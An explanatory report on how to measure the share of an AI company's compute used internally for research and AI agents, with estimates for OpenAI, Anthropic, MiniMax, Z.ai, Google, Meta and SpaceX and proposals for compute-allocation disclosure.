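# When a company's internal AI outweighs the rest of its computing: measurement, control and governance

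## What it means for internal AI to outweigh the rest of a company's computing

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run large numbers of specialised chips, which they can use to serve paying customers or to build their next model. Demand for the chips exceeds supply, so companies have to divide them between these uses. The internal share goes to experiments, training new models, and running AI systems that work for the staff. The majority threshold is the point at which this share becomes larger than all the company's other AI computing combined. It is an analytical test with no standard name or legal status.

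Some forecasters expect the internal share to grow. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that these companies may offer less to outsiders to stay ahead of competitors. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that leading companies will move computing power from serving customers and early training to later training stages, synthetic training data and automated research. Fast-growing customer demand works against this shift.

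### Chips and how to count them

The field calls computing power "compute", which here means the power of AI chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, these chips are the most important physical input to building and running AI systems (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Data centres are buildings that house thousands of these chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast links to one another.

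An AI developer may not own the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each use only part of the chip fleet that their parent company owns. A list of chip owners is therefore a poor guide to who decides what runs on the chips.

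Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Analysts therefore convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100.

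H100e measures the size of a fleet. The usual unit for compute used over time is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. In a day, ten thousand H100s use 240,000 GPU-hours if they all run the whole time, or 180,000 if a quarter of them sit idle. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Laws that refer to compute use FLOP, either the total used to train a model or the number a cluster of chips can perform each second.

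Peak speed is a rough measure, especially for running trained models, where memory and the links between chips also matter. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. If a company gives its newest chips to customers and its older ones to researchers, a count in H100e will understate how much capacity the customers get.

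### Inside and outside uses

AI developers use these chips almost entirely for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to get an output. Inference is external when it serves customers and internal when it serves the company itself. If an Anthropic engineer and a customer ask the same Claude model to fix the same bug, the chips do the same work, but only the engineer's request is internal inference.

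Some internal inference runs AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code and then launching an experiment to test it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. A wider definition is more useful for counting compute, one that covers a company's use of any model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model, because running a public model for staff takes up chips just as running an unreleased one does.

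Research compute is the compute a company spends on experiments, training, data generation and evaluation. Much of this is itself inference, so the labels overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how companies should record and report their use of chips, classifies those attempts as internal inference, together with evaluations and internal coding agents. They could also be called training, but both categories are internal, so the choice doesn't affect the comparison with the rest of the company's computing.

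### The internal share

The internal share puts these uses into one fraction:

**internal share = (research compute + other internal inference) ÷ all AI compute the company has in use**

A company crosses the majority threshold when this share passes one half.

Dean and Larsen give a sample disclosure for a hypothetical company that shows how to calculate the internal share. Research to make models more able (capabilities research) takes 64% of compute and other research takes 4%. Customers take 21%, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%. The remaining 7% is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Internal uses therefore make up 68 of the 93 percentage points in use, an internal share of 73%. Including idle chips in the total would lower the share to 68%.

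Two of the 21 points in the customers' portion of that sample are conversations that the company later uses for training. The chips that ran them served a customer and produced research data at the same time. The simple rule is to count these points as external, since a customer asked for the output, but the internal share then leaves out the research value that a company gets from training heavily on its customers' conversations.

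The internal share also combines safety research with capabilities research. Two companies could both have an internal share of 60% while one races to build a stronger model and the other studies how to control the models it has. Dean and Larsen separate the two kinds of work but concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report a similar breakdown regularly and have outside auditors check it. Lifland calls this verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) and proposes it as a first step towards pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given ability.

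Deciding which compute counts as a company's own is harder than classifying how it is used. Cloud companies run copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates in its documentation that counting this compute or not could change a developer's total by around 10 to 25%. If a company has 52 units of internal use and 48 of external use, its internal share is 52%. Including another 25 units that a cloud partner uses to run the company's models lowers that share to 42%. For a question about control, it seems right to exclude the partner's compute because, as Epoch AI points out, the developer may be unable to redirect those chips to research.

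The same problem is worse for labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI notes that Google's compute is split among Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. A hypothetical parent company with 100 units of compute might rent 50 to outsiders, use 10 to choose advertisements, and give 40 to its AI lab, which puts 30 into research and 10 into serving its users. The lab's internal share is 75%. The parent's is 60% if the rented chips count toward the tenants' total, and 30% if they count toward the parent's. All three figures are correct, but a comparison between companies is valid only if it uses the same boundary throughout.

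No accounting standard settles these choices. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports unresolved questions about which activities to count even in the simpler task of adding up one project's compute. The only open guidelines it identifies came from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of large technology companies.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

"Internal AI outweighs everything else" could mean at least three things, and a company can satisfy one without the others.

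- **The facility test:** research compute and internal inference together exceed all the company's other AI compute. This is the majority threshold.
- **The system test:** the compute that internal AI agents use or direct exceeds all the rest.
- **The labour test:** AI does more of the company's work than its staff do.

Take an invented company with 1,000 employees and 100,000 H100e in use.

| What the chips are doing | H100e | Internal? | Used or directed by AI agents? |
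| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers, including misuse checks | 40,000 | No | No |
| Training the next model | 25,000 | Yes | No |
| Experiments that staff started | 15,000 | Yes | No |
| Data generation and evaluation that staff set up | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| Experiments that agents started | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Running the agents themselves | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |

The internal rows add up to 60,000 H100e, so the company passes the facility test with a share of 60%. Its agents account for 10,000, a tenth of the total, so it fails the system test by a wide margin. If the agents do a fifth of the company's work and people do the rest, it fails the labour test too. Most of this company's internal compute is a tool that its employees use.

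Suppose instead that customers take 80,000 H100e, and agents running on 4,000 write nearly all the code, plan most of the experiments and handle the paperwork. The internal share is at most 20%, yet the company passes the labour test. This can happen because the amount of compute a piece of work needs has no fixed relation to the amount of labour in it. A training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks after a few people have made the decisions that shape it.

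The system test and the facility test are more closely tied. If the agents' compute is all internal, any company that passes the system test must also pass the facility test, because the agents' compute is part of the internal total. (This does not follow if agents also manage the chips that serve customers.) The system test is the hardest of the three to apply, because an ordinary record of chip use doesn't show who or what started each job. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would help by linking each research job to the agent that started it, if one did, and to any further agents and jobs that the job started in turn. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "directed". If an engineer asks for fifty variations of an experiment and an agent submits them, the log will name the agent, though the idea was the engineer's.

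Anthropic already treats compute and labour as separate quantities. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, has separate measures for how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company worries about a move from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads by making consequential choices, such as the direction of research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by Anthropic's measure, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That measure is close to a labour test but narrower, because it covers only research and development.

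There is a theoretical reason to keep the two apart as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats research as a matter of trying ideas: researchers, human or AI, come up with them and write the code, and compute runs the trials. In a model that Tadepalli borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, the rate of software progress is proportional to

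labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute with the same labour speeds progress up by about 37%, and doubling the labour with the same compute speeds it up by about 46%. The exponents are one modelling choice among several. Labour and compute enter as separate factors, which matters for the tests because a company could expand its research compute until it dominated the fleet while the same people kept doing the same share of the thinking.

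### Why one half

One half is a convenient threshold because it is easy to state and check, and above it internal AI literally uses most of the company's compute. Nobody has found anything that changes in a company when internal AI's share of its computing moves from 49% to 51%. Evidence might one day show that control over a company's decisions shifts at some other level, and there is no particular reason to expect that level to be 50%.

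The share can also change quickly. If the invented company finishes its training run and hands the 25,000 H100e to customers, its internal share falls from 60% to 35% overnight, even though the same people still run the company. An average over several months is therefore more meaningful than a reading on one day. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which is frequent enough to catch a large training run starting or ending. The share can even rise when research hasn't grown. If the same company lost half its customer traffic and the freed chips stood idle, its internal share would rise from 60% to 75%.

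The larger limitation is that a share doesn't measure the amount of compute. A company that devotes 10% of 2 million H100e to internal work uses 200,000, while a rival that devotes 80% of 100,000 uses 80,000. Only the rival is past the threshold, yet it has less than half as much compute for internal work. The share and the amount can also move in opposite directions, as they did at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that research fell from more than half of the company's compute in 2024 to about half in 2025, while the total roughly quadrupled. Research compute therefore at least roughly doubled, because even if research had used every chip in 2024, half of a fleet four times as large would be twice as much.

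### Concentration within a firm and between firms

Most writing about the concentration of compute is about how few companies hold most of it, rather than how each company divides its own. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term in this sense when it lists concentration among the properties that make compute practical to verify. How concentrated the market looks depends on whether one counts owners or users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five best-supplied AI developers together probably used less than half. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

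The internal share measures how one company divides its own compute, so it can be high or low however concentrated compute is among firms. A start-up with a few hundred chips and no customers has an internal share of 100% but almost none of the world's AI compute. A large company with half the world's AI compute, nearly all of it serving the public, could have an internal share of 10%. Multiplying a company's internal share by its share of the world's AI compute gives the fraction of world compute used for its internal work. For the large company this would be 5%, far more than the start-up has, although only the start-up is over the threshold.

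## Calculating the internal share at real companies

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate the internal share from indirect evidence, such as a bill for rented chips, the electricity supply of a data centre, or a remark on an earnings call. To calculate the share, they have to choose a unit, decide what counts as part of the company, and decide how to classify idle chips and ambiguous uses. Even with the same evidence, these choices can determine whether the estimate is above or below half.

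### Choosing a unit

Company accounts and press reports usually give spending. OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, and analysts can convert either figure into H100e. A company's own scheduling software can count GPU-hours, the most direct measure of the internal share, but outsiders rarely see those records.

If a company used the same kinds of chips, at the same price, for research and for serving customers, every unit of measurement would give the same internal share. In practice, it might serve customers with newer chips. Suppose it rents 100,000 H100s for research at $2 an hour each, and 50,000 newer chips for customers at $4 an hour each. Each newer chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and draws 1.5 times as much power.

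| Unit | Research | Customers | Internal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU-hours in each hour | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| Power (one H100 = 1) | 100,000 | 75,000 | 57% |
| Spending in each hour | $200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| H100e | 100,000 | 125,000 | 44% |

This invented company is well past the threshold by number of chips and short of it by their combined speed.

The choice of unit also changes the results at real companies. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's estimated compute spending grew about 2.3-fold, from $7 billion to $16 billion. Its power capacity grew about 3.2-fold, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that its H100e grew about 4.5-fold. Much of the gap arises because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. The spending figures also cover whole years, while the other two are for the end of December. Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI also depends on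 the unit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on rented compute in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity was 1.4 gigawatts according to an internal OpenAI memo, almost three quarters of OpenAI's.

Converting power into H100e adds uncertainty. Epoch AI starts from the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and makes assumptions about which generations OpenAI was using. It also assumes that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment. If the figure includes cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI's true compute could be up to about 30% below the estimate.

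None of these units measures the arithmetic that the chips perform. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a large training run keeps its chips busy, whereas experiments lose time to waiting, failed jobs and debugging. Utilisation is the proportion of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on a final training run at 30% utilisation and 90% on experiments at 10% utilisation, the training run performs a quarter of the operations.

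The effect of utilisation on the internal share is harder to predict. Experiments waste a lot of capacity, but serving customers does too, because inference usually achieves lower utilisation than training. Most of the available evidence is in dollars, but hours weighted by chip speed are probably the best unit for a question about control, because they measure the capacity a company gave to a purpose, however well the job used it.

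### Drawing the boundary

For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is fairly easy to decide which compute to count, because nearly all of it goes to AI models of the kind they sell. For Google and Meta, the internal share depends on whether an analyst looks at the AI lab or the whole parent company.

When one company rents a chip from another, both can count it. If Anthropic runs an experiment on a chip it rents from Google, Google can count the chip as serving a customer, and Anthropic can count it as doing internal research. Both descriptions are accurate, but adding the two companies' totals would count the chip twice.

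Some arrangements fit neither description. xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX, has agreed to share its data centres with Cursor, a maker of coding software, so they can develop models together. Epoch AI places the deal between a cloud contract and an acquisition. If xAI gets to use the resulting models, it seems reasonable to count the work as its own research, but one could also treat Cursor as a customer.

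For most borderline uses, it helps to ask who wanted the output. Answering a question from someone who uses a chatbot for free is external, even though it brings in no money, because the user wanted the answer. Adapting a model for one paying client is also external, because the client wanted the work. When a salesperson at an AI company asks the company's model to draft an email, that is internal inference, even though it has nothing to do with research.

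Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are harder to classify. Running one serves the public and is therefore external, but training one counts as internal under the definition of research compute. Some readers will find it odd to group an advertising model with an attempt to automate AI research, and an analyst could reasonably leave such training out. Doing so would change Meta's internal share a great deal but hardly affect Anthropic's.

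### Idle chips

Suppose a company has 50 units of compute in research, 30 serving customers and 20 idle. The formula for the internal share leaves out the idle units and gives 62.5%. But if the company keeps those 20 units spare to handle surges in customer demand, they arguably count as serving customers, and the share is 50%. If they are idle because researchers' jobs crashed, they count as research, and the share is 70%.

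Shares based on spending include idle chips, since a company pays for the chips it rents whether or not it uses them. The result then depends on which budget the company charged for the idle chips.

Counts of chips sold also overstate the computing power in use, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running at that point; if it takes six months, about 12 million were. A three-month delay lowers the estimate for Google's running fleet from about 5 million H100e to about 4 million.

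### OpenAI and Anthropic up to 2025

The clearest case of a large company past the threshold is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $7 billion on compute that year, as Longterm Wiki summarises the analysis, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference:

5 ÷ (5 + 2) = 71%

OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between internal work and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is too rough to show whether the internal share was above or below half. The inference figure also includes all use of finished models, so any use by OpenAI's own staff should be counted as internal instead.

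*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives more recent figures for OpenAI's total costs, taken from audited 2025 accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Those payments roughly match the $16 billion that news reports gave for OpenAI's cloud compute, although OpenAI has other suppliers and some of the money may not have been for chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

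Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month. If this continued for long, it would raise the internal share, though how much would depend on the starting level. The spending figure is also based on customer prices, which include a profit margin, so it can't properly be added to OpenAI's chip costs.

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI worked from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as all of its research compute. Revenue was $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on the direct cost of providing the service. Epoch AI treats that as inference:

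4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 2.7) = 60%

Both halves of this calculation are approximate. The direct cost of a service can include items other than chips, such as customer support. If it does, the true internal share is higher. The Information's figures were projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

The result also depends on whether the total includes the compute that cloud partners use to run Anthropic's models, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly an extra 25%. Adding that to the $6.8 billion, and counting all of the added compute as external, lowers the internal share to 48%, so Anthropic is above the threshold in 2025 only if the partners' chips are left out.

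Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had much higher internal shares. Both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Based on these accounts, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, an internal share of 79%. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year, a share of 95%. These are the most reliable figures available for any AI developer, but both companies spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did. A young company with few customers will have a high internal share almost regardless of how it operates.

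### How much compute the shares represent

At the end of 2025 the five largest American developers had the following compute, according to Epoch AI. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
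| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) produces its ranges by giving each uncertain input, such as the mix of chips, a spread of plausible values, drawing from those spreads many times, and reporting the middle 90% of the results. Some of the spreads are guesses. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chip fleets.

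Multiplying these figures by the internal shares gives about 630,000 to 1.09 million H100e for internal work at OpenAI (50%) and about 510,000 to 1.03 million at Anthropic (60%). These estimates are rough because they apply a share of a year's spending to the fleet at the end of that year. Anthropic had the higher internal share, but the ranges overlap so much that either company could have had more compute for research.

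### Final training runs are a small part of research compute

A company's internal compute covers more than the training of its next model. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced released models. The rest of the research budget pays for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases.

They estimate the cost of a run from the number of operations it needed:

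cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For example, an H800, a version of the H100 made for China, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu let the utilisation and the price vary over plausible ranges. They matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model.

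| Company | Period of spending | Final runs as a share of research compute spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost about $18 million to train, with a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but keeps the research behind it in the total.

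Three companies are too few to show whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. They might, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

Estimates of internal use based on the size of published models can be far too low. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, or 7% of its spending on compute. An observer who counted only those runs would have missed nine tenths of the research compute and concluded that OpenAI was far below the threshold, when it was well above it that year.

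### Anthropic's 2026 securities filing

The best evidence on Anthropic now comes from its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the direct cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion. That matches the 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, since 15% of the $16.3 billion in revenue is about $2.4 billion.

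Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the total leaves everything else that Anthropic spent on compute:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Remainder | about $1.3 billion | about $6.5 billion |
| Remainder as a share of the total | 56% | 73% |

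If the whole remainder was internal, Anthropic's internal share rose from 56% to 73% in a year. It rose even though revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, because the cost of serving customers little more than doubled while the remainder grew fivefold.

The remainder probably isn't all internal. It could include the cost of serving free users, if Anthropic records that elsewhere, and the cost of idle chips. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes some spare capacity likely. But these errors would have to be large to change the conclusion. The share would fall to one half only if about $2.1 billion of the remainder, nearly a third, were external use, or if about $4.1 billion were idle chips, which drop out of the calculation entirely. Adding 25% to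 the total for models that cloud partners run, as in the 2025 calculation, lowers the share to about 59%.

The filing also supports the earlier estimate of Anthropic's total compute expense for 2025. The expense for the first nine months was $4.381 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would leave about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is plausible, because the expense was about $2.0 billion in the third quarter and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This comparison doesn't test the split between training and inference.

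Kahn also reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. This is more than the $8.945 billion it spent on compute for all purposes, so it can't be right as described. The figure may be the whole research budget, including salaries. Using it with the $2.4 billion would give an unreliable internal share of 80%.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose to $9.863 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined. Sacra reports that about $5 billion of this was for short-term compute, which cost more than Anthropic's usual contracts. Such price differences can distort an internal share based on spending. Suppose the short-term chips cost 50% more per hour than the others and did all the work for customers, while the other chips did only internal work. The internal share would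 be 49% by spending but 59% by chip-hours. If researchers had used the expensive chips instead, spending would overstate the internal share of chip-hours.

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct a project on AI companies' disclosures, criticise the filing for what it leaves out. Three of the gaps bear on the internal share:

- Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers. (A token is a small piece of text, and the unit in which Anthropic bills most of its usage.) With that number, an outsider could estimate how much compute customers needed and compare it with the total.
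- It doesn't disclose how much of the capacity it has contracted for has arrived or is in use, so outsiders can't separate research from idle chips.
- It doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. More than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, so the treatment of compute that partners run matters more for Anthropic than for most companies.

Changes in accounting will make later years harder to compare. Anthropic has mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading their cost over time. If Anthropic used leased chips mainly for internal work and cloud services mainly for customers, or the reverse, the internal share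 calculated from its accounts could change even if its actual use of computing did not.

Anthropic presumably has much of the missing information. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to decide which jobs run on which chips across its cloud suppliers. Such software has to track what each job is and where it runs. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that its information is incomplete and may change, and the SEC can ask for more before the filing takes effect. The annual accounts in the filing have passed an audit, but the 2026 figures have not.

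### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The figures people quote for Google and Meta usually describe how much of the parent's compute goes to its AI lab, which is different from the internal share. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. That figure includes running Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for the public, so a lab could receive 45% of its parent's chips and use most of them to serve customers.

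Google said in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute that year would go to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and provides Gemini to businesses. If all of that serves customers, the internal share for Google as a whole must be below one half. It is probably well below, because the remaining compute also has to run search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini. This limit does not hold if rented chips are counted as the tenants' compute instead of Google's. It also does not apply to Google DeepMind considered separately, whose internal share could be anywhere from low to very high.

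Third-party estimates suggest that Meta split its compute roughly equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. This split doesn't give the internal share, because some of the frontier half answered questions from users of Meta's AI products and some of the other half trained recommendation models. In late 2025, Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority and signed large deals to rent extra compute, so Epoch AI thinks the share used for frontier work may have grown. Meta could now be past the threshold, but the mid-2025 figure is too old and too coarse to show whether it is.

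SpaceX is the clearest case of a developer renting out its data centres. In 2026 it rented Anthropic the entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the contract at $1.25 billion a month, and according to Forlini the two companies' deals could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

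These rentals can raise or lower SpaceX's internal share, depending on whose compute the rented chips count as. SpaceX's AI unit had 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and renting out Colossus 1 leaves it with 315,000. If 250,000 of those do research and the rest serve users, the internal share is 79% when the rented chips count as Anthropic's and 41% when they count as SpaceX's. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips it rents, so the higher figure is the better guide to how SpaceX uses the compute it still controls.

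### The estimates side by side

The shares below leave out models that cloud partners run, except in the row for Google as a whole, where everything Google's cloud business does counts as external.

| Company | Date | Unit | Internal share | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Spending | 71% | Moderate: an outside estimate, but far from one half |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Reported figures for compute use | About 50% | Low for the threshold: could be on either side |
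| Anthropic | 2025 | Spending | 60% | Moderate: the filing supports the total, and the split relies on press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Accounting expense | About 73%, if everything except serving customers is internal | Moderate: company totals, unaudited, with an inferred split |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | Spending | 79% | High: published accounts |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | Spending | 95% | Fairly high: published accounts, which omit the cost of research hardware it owns |
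| Google, whole company | 2026 | Share of machine-learning compute | Below 50% | Good as an upper limit, based on a company forecast |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | H100e | Unknown | Only a total, with a wide range |
| Meta, whole company | Mid-2025 | Share of AI compute | Unknown; about 50% went to frontier AI | Low: third-party estimates from before a change of strategy |
| SpaceXAI | End of 2025 | H100e | Unknown | Good for the total, with no split between research and users |

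## How internal compute becomes work done by AI

The internal share doesn't show whether a company's chips are running experiments that people designed or agents that do most of the work themselves. The system test and the labour test depend on which it is.

### From chips to agents

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. Some of the tokens an agent writes form commands, such as to edit a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

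Some of an agent's commands start new jobs on the company's chips. An agent that launches an experiment uses compute to run both itself and the experiment, and the experiment can use much more. Agents can also hand work to other agents, sometimes dozens of separate tasks at a time, according to Wheatley.

Take again the invented company with 1,000 employees and 100,000 H100e, which runs its agents on 4,000 H100e. The number of agents that can work at once is roughly:

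**agents = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × fraction spent writing) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each agent)**

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 4,000 H100e | The invented company |
| Peak speed of an H100 | 1,979 trillion operations a second | Epoch AI's list of chip specifications |
| Utilisation | 10% | Assumption: inference usually achieves less than training |
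| Fraction of arithmetic spent writing | One half | Assumption: the rest goes on reading files and results |
| Operations per token | 400 billion | One multiplication and one addition for each of an assumed 200 billion active parameters |
| Writing speed of an agent | 50 tokens a second | Assumption |

(Active parameters are the numbers inside the model that take part in producing a given token.)

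The chips generate about 990,000 tokens a second, enough for about 20,000 agents, or five per H100e and 20 per employee. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so the company gets about 83 agent-hours for each hour that an employee with a 40-hour week works.

Only the peak speed in this calculation is firm, because the leading American developers don't publish the size of their models or how efficiently they run them. The same chips would run about 1,200 agents if the model has a trillion active parameters and utilisation is 3%, or about 160,000 if it has 50 billion active parameters and utilisation is 20%. Memory limits could lower any of these figures, since the chips have to store the text each agent is working from. But an agent waiting for a test to finish needs almost no arithmetic, so a company could have more agents open than the formula gives.

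At five agents per H100e, Anthropic's estimated fleet of 1.19 million H100e could run about 6 million agents. That would leave no chips to serve customers, train models or run the agents' experiments.

### Why the number of agents isn't the amount of work

Ten agents that find the same bug have done one agent's worth of useful work. Agents also produce work that nobody can use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at code changes that AI agents wrote for a standard programming benchmark. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Agents have improved since then, but passing a test still does not guarantee that the work is useful.

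Even when agents write good code, they speed up only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing ideas and interpreting results. If agents made the coding instantaneous, the researcher would get twice as much done, and adding more coding agents wouldn't increase that further.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. The estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

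The proportion of code that AI writes is even less informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder, which puts the figure at over 90%, both report that people at Anthropic still made most of the important research decisions. The Next Web also describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000. To match that ratio, the invented company, which has 20 agents per employee, would need each agent to do the work of 50 people.

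### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's September 2026 index of AI-led research uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. At the levels in between, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

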